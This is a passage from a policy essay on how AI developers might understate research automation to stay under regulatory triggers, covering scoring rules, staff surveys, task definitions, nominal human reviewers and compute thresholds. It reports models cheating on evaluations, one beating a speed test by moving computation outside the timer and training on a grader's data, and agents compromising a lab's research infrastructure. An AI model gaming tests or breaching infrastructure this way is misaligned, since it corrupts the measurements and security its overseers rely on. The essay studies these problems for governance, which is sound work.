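| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Past the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although every row uses the same model and runs. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The most accurate rate depends on what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the four as failures understates its ability if it could have solved some honestly. Leaving them out overstates its ability if it cheated mostly on tasks that were too hard for it. In METR's case, leaving out the cheating runs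 also removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

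A trigger would need a rule for cheating, and it would matter a great deal who wrote it. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a developer could report 11.3 hours and correctly say that it had used METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. That method makes sense for measuring whether a model can do honest work. It is risky for a safety trigger, because a model that finds hidden answers has shown considerable skill but gets the same score as one that accomplished nothing.

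METR also believes that the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A developer that wrote its own tests could therefore lower its score by leaving a flaw in the tasks, doing little to discourage the model from using it, and marking each such run as a failure. No one has reported a developer doing this, but the opportunity exists because new models keep finding flaws their testers missed. During Anthropic's evaluations, Mythos Preview beat a speed test by moving the computation into a part of the program the timer did not cover. On a forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic's scoring excluded runs with such problems, and staff checked every top-scoring run by hand.

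Choosing whether to report the average or the best of several runs also has a large effect. In most of its research tests, Anthropic ran the model 30 times and reported the best result, which makes a model look stronger. On a set of 45 difficult software problems, it instead averaged ten runs, and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24, just under the threshold of 22.5. A model that solves a problem in 10 percent of attempts has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts, so a developer could accurately call the result a failure or a success.

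### Who answers, and how the company counts

Because its automated tests had stopped being informative, Anthropic based its decision about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The key question was whether better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

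Anthropic then contacted the five participants who had not answered "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several of them had given other answers inconsistent with that response, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

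In its original review, METR (2026) found that this sentence was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested saying instead that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up. METR dropped this criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

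METR had more serious objections to the survey itself. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. Even if everyone had chosen it, the result could not have supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

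METR thought the survey's framing might also have influenced the answers. The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of safeguards, and level 4 was stricter than the level Anthropic was then applying. Staff read in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs in deciding whether the model had reached that level. The most important question was in a table labeled as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could therefore tell which answer would be convenient and which one the company expected. METR called the wording a minor issue but recommended more neutral language.

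METR also classed the follow-ups as a minor issue. People may find it harder to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

Following up on only one kind of answer can bias the result even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees believe a model meets the threshold, and that each employee has a one-in-four chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, six will say yes, three of them by mistake. If the company follows up with only those six, it will correct the three mistakes and report three believers. Checking all 16 would have found the fourth, who said no by mistake.

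The sample was also small. If the 16 had been a random sample, five dissenters would be consistent with anywhere from 11 to 59 percent of technical staff disagreeing. But the sample was not random. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, and this time the company deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It said that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model cannot judge it well. Both concerns are legitimate, and the choice of whom to survey affects the result. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had increased their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, which Anthropic described as more modest than the estimates from its heaviest users in earlier surveys. The median was 100 percent and the mean was 152 percent. If a trigger applied when AI more than doubled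 researchers' output, the mean would meet it but the median would not.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on that evidence alone. It agreed because of the results of its own tests, and because the public had been using the model for months without credible reports that it had automated any important field. Evidence from public use comes too late for a trigger that has to apply before release, and it would never exist for a model that a developer used only internally.

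Two other things favour Anthropic. It had not set a number of yes answers in advance, but it expected a model past the threshold to get many of them from staff in most areas of the company. Five out of 16 would arguably have fallen short of that, so the follow-ups may not have changed the decision. Anthropic also published the original split in the system card and admitted that it was unclear how close the model was to the threshold. The summary of the Risk Report described the model much more confidently, as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The two statements are compatible, because replacing an entry-level researcher is easier than automating a whole field. But someone who read only the summary would not have known that Anthropic considered the easier case a grey zone.

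In the next survey, in April, one of 18 staff thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of getting there with three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't. The initial answers to the two surveys were very similar, with five dissenters each time. The final account reported no dissenters for the earlier survey and five for the April one, and the main difference between the two was the follow-up.

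Neither survey decided the matter on its own. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic called this an informed decision but admitted that its basis was hard to explain to others. The judgement may well have been right, but if a law's trigger depended on one executive's impression, it would be hard for a court to prove bad faith or for the executive to disprove it.

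Outside review is an imperfect check on such judgements. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review. It redacted nothing, but METR wants this right limited to sensitive information in future. OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on its confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. Anthropic's August report had no outside review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but had not, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

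### What staff believe about their own speed

METR distrusted the survey partly because of its own research on software developers. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent.

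The programmers in METR's trial gave estimates that were wrong by about 40 percentage points, although they had just done the work themselves and had no reason to mislead anyone. Such mistakes make automation look greater than it is, so they would push an AI developer towards a trigger based on speed. But if staff reported a speed-up above the threshold, management could also cite the trial as an excuse to mark their answers down. The trial tested early-2025 tools on code that the programmers already knew very well, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory using models from late 2026.

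METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18 percent for programmers who had taken part in the first trial (with an interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and by an estimated 4 percent for new recruits (15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer). METR did not trust these results because some programmers had refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial had lost the people and tasks for which AI was probably most useful, so METR believed the true speed-up was larger and began changing the design.

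A company that wanted a low figure could therefore run a proper randomised trial, let its staff choose which tasks to submit, and honestly report the result. The method would look more rigorous than a survey. The selection bias would grow as AI became more useful, because fewer people would agree to work without it.

### Leaving it unmeasured

If a rule applies once a measured quantity passes a set level, a developer can also avoid it by not measuring that quantity. Complying with the invented law described earlier costs $200 million a year. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that it is over the threshold, and a formal test costs $5 million. If the developer runs the test and accepts the result, its expected cost for the first year is $105 million. If the law doesn't require a test, the developer can skip it and pay nothing.

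The same incentive affects which results become public. A developer can run a quick private check and pay for a formal, published test only if the result is comfortably low. If the result is high, it can decide that the method needs more work. Regulators would then see mainly measurements from developers below the threshold, and might conclude that automation was rare when the highly automated laboratories were not reporting.

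This is a prediction based on incentives. There does not appear to be public evidence that an AI developer has avoided measuring its research automation to escape an obligation, and without a binding trigger, developers have had little reason to. They also have strong commercial reasons to measure, because they need to know which tools save time and where to spend their computing budget. Collecting this data but never calculating the figure the law refers to is much easier than not measuring at all.

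A developer can also measure vaguely. If one answer option covers everything below 50 percent, management learns little about how close the model is to the trigger. METR recommended that Anthropic also report indicators such as its spending on various inputs to AI research and the efficiency of its algorithms over time, which could give earlier warning. Companies already have good reasons to record their spending, so a developer that did not report it could not claim that it was too hard to measure. A legal duty to measure would remove much of this problem, though the developer would still decide how to measure.

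### Volkswagen and the German banks

Two cases from other industries show how inaccurate a firm's own measurements can be when a lower number saves it money. Issues in Science and Technology describes Volkswagen software that recognised an emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

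Regulators had tested these cars for years without noticing the software. The discovery began in 2013, when researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen eventually admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. This was fraud because engineers had built a device to produce a false result.

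The banks' conduct was harder to prosecute. Under the Basel II rules, which took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could use their own models to estimate the chance that each borrower would default. A formula then used that estimate to set how much capital the bank had to hold against the loan. For a standard corporate loan, lowering the estimated chance of default from 2 to 1 percent cut the required capital from about €9.20 to €7.40 for every €100 lent. Supervisors had to approve the models, but the banks built them and supplied the data.

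*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, examines the results in Germany. Banks there moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the economists could compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the old, fixed requirements. The models underestimated default rates by between half and one percentage point. Loans under the models defaulted more often and lost more money, yet the banks held less capital against them. Banks that had more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

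The financial crisis began soon after the new rules and could have made honest estimates look too low, but it hit both groups of loans. The most telling evidence is that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans whose risk their models understated, which suggests that some people at the banks knew the risk was higher. This doesn't prove fraud. The staff who set interest rates may not have built the models, and a modeller who made a series of optimistic but defensible assumptions might sincerely have believed the result.

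AI developers' position is more like the banks' than Volkswagen's, because they design their own tests, the standards are unsettled, and dozens of small, individually defensible decisions can produce a low figure. Software that weakened a model whenever it detected a test would be the equivalent of Volkswagen's, and a developer caught using it would have no defence. It would be much harder to punish a developer for weak elicitation, a favourable scoring rule or a vague survey.

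As with the French headcounts, investigators needed a second record independent of the official measurement, which was emissions on a real road in one case and the interest rate on a loan in the other. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the interest rate may be how it uses the model. If a developer reported that a model could not do an entry-level researcher's work, but had stopped hiring entry-level researchers and was giving the model their tasks, an inspector would have good reason to doubt that the developer believed its own report.

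## Defining research tasks narrowly

A trigger could avoid disputes about tests by counting the work that AI systems do. Someone then has to decide what counts as one task, which tasks are research, and whether an AI system or a person did each one. A developer that makes these decisions itself can lower the share of research it reports as automated without changing a test score or much about how its laboratory runs.

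Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which other software uses its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A developer could count this as one task or 800, and as research infrastructure or ordinary maintenance. Anthropic offers it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so a rule that counted only work taken over from people would exclude it. If the rule instead counted the time a person would have needed, the fixes would make up about a third of a month's work in a group of 100 people.

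### One week of work, counted eight ways

In a hypothetical laboratory, AI systems lead 60 one-hour tasks a week and people lead 40 five-hour tasks.

| Way of counting | AI's part | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Hours worked | 60 | 260 | 23% |
| Tasks, with a 15-minute human review of each AI task logged separately | 60 | 160 | 37.5% |
| Hours worked, including those reviews | 60 | 275 | 22% |
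| Tasks, with human work logged in one-hour steps | 60 | 260 | 23% |
| Tasks, leaving out of AI's part the 30 in which a person corrected the AI | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Hours worked, if the AI takes 12 minutes per task | 12 | 212 | 6% |
| Hours a person would have needed, at three hours per AI task | 180 | 380 | 47% |

Under the invented law with a threshold of 50 percent, only the plain count of tasks puts this laboratory over the line.

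Logging the reviews is a pure reporting response if people were already checking the AI's output. A count of tasks gives a 15-minute review the same weight as a five-hour experiment, so 60 new entries greatly change the AI's share of tasks. They add only 15 hours to the week, so its share of hours barely changes. Hours also resist splitting and bundling. If the laboratory grouped the AI's 60 tasks into six projects but didn't group the human tasks, the AI would lead 6 of 46 tasks, or 13 percent, but it would still have worked 60 of the 260 hours.

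An AI's share of hours worked falls as it gets faster. When it needs 12 minutes per task instead of an hour, its share falls to 6 percent, though it does as much as before. Human hours do not fall to match, because people who no longer do the easy tasks fill their week with the hard ones. A trigger based on hours worked would therefore become harder to reach as the agents improved, unless the laboratory gave them much more to do.

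Weighting each AI task by the time a person would have needed solves that problem, but someone has to estimate the time. The laboratory is under the threshold if the estimate is three hours per task and exactly on it if the estimate is three hours and twenty minutes. No one can check the estimate against the time a person actually took, because no person did the work.

### Which work is research

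Anthropic, like Toner and colleagues, separates engineering from research, by which it means choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. A developer in the same position could exclude all of that code by arguing that a research automation trigger covers only research in this narrower sense.

Defining research tasks narrowly could greatly reduce AI's measured share of the work. If engineering took 70 percent of a laboratory's working time and AI did 80 percent of the engineering and 10 percent of everything else, AI's share would be 59 percent under a broad definition that includes engineering and 10 percent under a narrow one that excludes it.

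The narrow definition has a serious argument in its favour. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, so a laboratory that automates coding but relies on human judgement may still progress only as fast as that judgement allows. Anthropic considered this argument and disagreed because it thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude already does well. If Anthropic is right, a trigger that counted only the choice of ideas would miss most of what speeds up research. METR's point that research can accelerate greatly before full automation supports the same conclusion.

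Humans may not keep doing the narrowly defined tasks for long either. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, these percentages don't show how models compare with researchers in general, but the increase is informative.

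OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents into six phases defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the agents write. A developer could misleadingly cite a result like this as evidence that people still do the planning. The result compares the agents' planning with their other output, and coding takes many more words than a decision does. Measuring the agents' share of all planning would also require counting the planning that people do.

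Other industries have fought over what counts as research. Yew and colleagues note that Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. The EU AI Act creates a similar incentive to call an activity research, because it exempts models and systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. A company could therefore have reason to describe the same internal agent as a research tool to European officials and as an engineering tool to a regulator enforcing a trigger. Such labels do not always work. For example, several defendants in American patent cases tried and failed to claim an experimental use exemption for activities that earned them money.

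### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition concerns what a system can do, but it doesn't specify a success rate or a share of the laboratory's work. "Well-defined" excludes turning a vague question into a task someone can carry out, which is a good part of research. "Under human direction" allows a great deal of human help.

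OpenAI wanted to reach this goal, so it had reason to read its definition generously. If reaching the goal brought obligations, a developer could use the same evidence to argue that it had not been reached. Between roughly February and July, a person intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI counts these tasks as successes, which is fair for an intern whom people are supposed to direct. A developer that wanted to stay under a trigger could count only tasks completed without intervention, which would exclude more than half of the successes of that length, however much of the work the agent did.

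The success rates also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcomes OpenAI could determine. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Staff may never delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, so agents could have a high success rate on delegated tasks while doing only a small share of all research.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that, by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agents running, so at that ratio agents account for 76 percent of total hours. The figure measures activity and is weak evidence of output, because eight hours of running time could yield a week's worth of useful code or a series of failed attempts. It may nonetheless sound as if each researcher had gained three colleagues, as Jungco (2026) observed in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

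The ratio also depends on who counts as a human researcher. OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support. If a third of the people in a similar organisation were support staff, leaving them out would raise a ratio of 3.1 to about 4.7, so a developer close to a trigger would have reason to count them.

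A rule about the typical researcher would not describe the whole organisation either. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A developer could report the median accurately even if a small group had automated most of its work.

Anthropic has published a ratio that looks similar. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. That ratio covers only interactive agents. Anthropic also reported about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Running around the clock, that many agents would work the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour days every day. With a hypothetical 5,000 employees, the ratio would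 be 18 to one. A rule that compared agents' hours with people's would have to specify which agents count, and it could not use the two companies' published ratios as they stand.

### Anthropic's automation index

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that AI companies could publish: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic built a prototype of the first, called the R&D Automation Index.

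The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

- At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
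- At AL5, AI could find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

In August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. A 50 percent trigger would therefore already apply to Anthropic if it counted work at AL3 or above, but not if it counted only AL4.

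At least 64 percent of the work is at AL3, just below AL4, the level used for the index's headline number. The boundary between them depends on how much of a task the AI completes and how closely a person directs it, and both are matters of degree. A more generous reading that moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4 would raise Claude's share from 26 to more than 32 percent, and a stricter one that moved a quarter of the AL4 work down would lower it to about 20 percent.

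A developer could also move tasks across the boundary by changing how staff give instructions. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run is slow and checks the answer the next day, she has let the agent lead. If she splits the same investigation into six steps and approves each one, she is directing it closely. The change is partly real because it takes more of her time, but the agent does the same work.

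Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the total covers only work that appears in those records. People may settle a research direction over lunch and write nothing down, which would make AI's share look too large. Agents may run long chains of jobs that no employee mentions, which would make that share look too small. A developer that wanted a low figure could encourage staff to document their own decisions thoroughly and their agents' work briefly.

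Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. People could hardly read so many records, and a model applies the same instructions to each one, but the developer chooses the model and writes the instructions. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A model might credit an agent with work that a person had planned in a meeting, or count a polite "looks good" as supervision.

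One advantage of ratings by a model over a staff survey is that an outsider with access to the records could rerun the same instructions, try a different model, or have people rate a sample, and see how much the result changed. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like this one. If that access includes the records and the rating instructions, the index will be easier to check than most of the company's earlier evidence.

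### The nominal human

Many definitions of automation require that no people be involved. Anthropic's smaller trigger for internal models, for instance, covers only "fully autonomous" research. A developer could therefore keep a system from counting as autonomous by adding a person who has little influence on what it does.

The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, meaning some independence from human involvement and some ability to operate without human intervention. A firm could have its system only offer advice, so that nothing happens until an employee clicks a button, and argue that the system has no real autonomy and falls outside the law. Yew and colleagues call this a human veneer and offer it as a hypothesis about how firms may behave. The employee may approve almost everything, since people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. The argument might fail, because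 the Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and many scholars read its definition broadly. But other scholars have argued that a company can sometimes escape American medical device rules in a similar way, by having a health professional review the software's output.

Chrysler designed a small vehicle for the 2001 model year to count as a light truck instead of a passenger car, which brought lighter environmental requirements. Buyers could still use it as a car. Similarly, adding a nominal reviewer can change how a research task is classified.

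In AI research, it can be hard to tell whether a human's role is nominal or meaningful. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings. After 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and according to Anthropic, setting the direction was their only meaningful role.

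Choosing the problem was a real human contribution, since a bad choice would have wasted all 800 hours. It also kept the project below AL5, which requires the AI to find the problem itself. But a developer could let agents draft a list of problems and have an employee quickly pick ten, and a person would still formally have set the direction.

Review has the same weakness, because agents produce more than people can read. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. In response, employees have built tools to monitor the agents, and Anthropic has Claude check proposed changes to its code. Anthropic's automated monitors pass about 50 high-priority cases a week to people, out of roughly 100,000 transcripts that one of the monitors flags. These figures leave out the supervision staff give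 to agents they launch themselves, but they suggest that "a person supervises" could mean anything from careful reading to an occasional glance at a dashboard.

A regulator could ask how often reviewers change or reject the AI's work, but a low rate might mean either that no one is paying attention or that the work is good. Anthropic says that its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less over the past year, and a rule that treated this as evidence of careless review would penalise better models. The time per review is more informative. In the invented laboratory, a person who spent 15 minutes on each of the 60 AI tasks would need 15 hours a week. A person who spent one minute on each would need only one hour, and the developer could still truthfully report that a person had approved every task. Planting known errors in the work and checking whether reviewers caught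 them would be a better test still.

Ignoring reviewers would solve the counting problem but remove a reason to employ them, and lawmakers worried about research automation presumably want careful review. A rule could count a task as AI-led whether or not a person approves it, and reward real oversight separately with lighter obligations. Anti-circumvention law, which lets authorities disregard an arrangement that exists mainly to escape a rule, might catch the most blatant cases.

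### Twice as fast as what

Anthropic's speed threshold doesn't rely on counting tasks, but people already disagree about whether the company has crossed it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR examined the company's research from the inside and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's work on AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company already seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

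Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold depends on the baseline, because its policy requires progress to double both the expected rate and the fastest pre-automation rate. If a capability index now rose by 20 points a year, after averaging 10 points a year before automation, the speed-up would be 2. Measured against a fastest stretch of 12 points a year, it would be 1.7, and Anthropic would be under its threshold. Anthropic's engineers were already using AI agents to write code for much of 2025, so METR's comparison period included some automation. If that help sped up progress, the rate without it was lower and the true multiple is higher than METR's estimate.

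The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are counted. According to thezvi, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its earlier rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. A company that left out its internal models would get an estimate further below a threshold of 2, even though its researchers use those models.

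Outsiders cannot easily settle this question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and how much its conclusions depended on it. It also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

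## Moving work to models, companies and countries outside the count

A developer can avoid a trigger without changing its tests or task definitions by moving the automated work to a different model, a different company or a subsidiary abroad that the rule doesn't cover. Changing models is the easiest, because it doesn't require a contract or moving staff.

### OpenAI's switch away from Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra, one of its newest models, and measured the effects. On 7 August it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework. From then on, staff could run Astra only in research environments with higher security. In a post that month, OpenAI described controls such as cutting off higher-risk work from the internet, and said that work involving Astra needed its strictest safeguards.

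A few weeks later, OpenAI reported how the restriction had affected the allocation of its GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The figures cover reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. In the week after the restriction, GPU allocation fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 percent for other models. The rise made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

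OpenAI did not publish the shares behind these percentages, but they can be calculated. If *A* is Astra's original allocation and *O* is everyone else's, then 0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, which makes *O* about 2.9 times as large as *A*. Astra therefore had about 25 percent of the total before the restriction and about 11 percent a week later, while the total fell by only 2.3 percent.

This was compliance with a safety rule, not an attempt to stay under a threshold. The evidence is also thin, because OpenAI measured itself, for one week, in one kind of work. The starting point was unusual too. OpenAI had already tightened its training systems on 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and most of Astra's allocation in the following weeks went to testing the new protections. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and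 fits reports from researchers who had found other uses for the chips.

Even so, it is probably the best available evidence of how fast a laboratory can rearrange its work when a rule names a model. If a law applied once named models used more than 20 percent of a developer's research computing, a developer with the same figures would have gone from well above the threshold to well below it in a week, while using nearly as many chips as before. A regulator could not have told from the data whether the developer was obeying a security rule or avoiding a trigger.

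How much research a developer gives up by switching models depends on how good the substitute is, which GPU counts don't measure. If the substitute is nearly as good, the trigger barely slows research. If it is much worse, a 2.3 percent fall in computing greatly understates the loss. Moving the work to a weaker model helps lawmakers who fear what one particular model might do inside a laboratory, but does little for those who fear that research will outrun human understanding of it.

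A rule that names models also needs a way to tell when a model is new. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that developers often make models by adjusting, combining or adding software to existing ones, so there is no clear line between an update and a new model. They also ask whether a system of dozens or hundreds of small models is less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train. A developer could give its research work to such a system without any single model in it being covered.

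In another of their examples, a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor that needs less computing than the threshold. Should the successor count because a covered model invented its design? What if people or uncovered models did much of the inventing? A rule applied to each model separately would not cover the successor, and the better the automated research went, the more of the resulting models would fall outside the rule.

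### Lowering the compute count

The triggers now in law mostly count the computing operations used to train a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how a developer could get a more capable model without raising that count. The paper covers the EU AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order, so the details of its US analysis are out of date, but the techniques still work.

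One way to stay below a computing threshold is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can cut training computing by up to a factor of ten. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^26 operations from scratch might then take 5 × 10^25, which is half of California's threshold but five times the EU's. Distillation avoids the most regulation when the original model is also below the threshold, because then neither model is covered. If the original is above it, the developer already has a covered model, but the duties for that model may not extend to the distilled one, which could then do the research.

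A developer could also train a model to just under the threshold, then continue training and call it fine-tuning, the shorter stage that adapts a trained model to particular uses. The executive order didn't say whether to add the two stages together. California's law counts later fine-tuning, which mostly closes this route there. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves another 20 to 76 percent, according to Pistillo and Villalobos.

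The largest reductions in training computing come from shifting it to inference, which means running the finished model. A model that gets more time to work on a problem usually does better. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing than usual for inference typically makes up for 100 times less training. Since the thresholds count only training, a developer could cut it from 10^26 operations to 10^24 and fall outside the rule.

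However, the developer must run the extra inference every time it uses the model. Suppose a research task normally takes 10^17 operations and takes 10^20 after the shift. The developer has saved 9.9 × 10^25 operations on training, enough for about 990,000 tasks. A small team that uses the model for a few hard problems would never use up the saving. A laboratory whose agents finish 20,000 tasks a day would use it up in 50 days, and after that the smaller model would have used more computation in total than the larger one. The shift might still be worth it if compliance is burdensome enough, but it is least attractive for laboratories that have automated most of their work.

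Developers have also moved in this direction for ordinary commercial reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, which improved through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning on each question. Many people had expected a much larger training run. A far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding, and they judge that it almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer that chose this approach to avoid a threshold would therefore look just like one that was following the field.

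Developers could also exploit ambiguity in what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it is unsettled whether to count the computing that generates artificial training data, whether to count twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether to count experiments that yield no improvement. If a developer spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on training and 0.3 × 10^26 on generating the data, the total exceeds California's threshold only if data generation counts. States could settle these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and not in its neighbour.

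Where a law uses training compute to decide which models to examine, these problems could let a laboratory automate much of its research with models that no one examines.

### Dividing a workload among providers

A developer could try to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run across several accounts or cloud companies, so that each provider sees only a workload below the threshold. Money launderers similarly divide large transfers into small ones so that banks do not report them, a practice known as structuring. A developer could also try to disguise the run as another kind of job.

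Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could usually catch developers who split training across accounts or cloud providers. Providers already record how much hardware a customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between machines, without reading the customer's code. In the proposed method, a program sorts workloads into training, possible training and other work, then adds up each customer's possible training across accounts and providers. If the total is high enough, it flags the customer for inspection. Seferis and Fist would accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. They argue that disguising a workload is of limited use, because a customer can add activity to it but can't remove the computing that training needs. Fist also co-wrote the Institute for Progress proposal on automated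 research.

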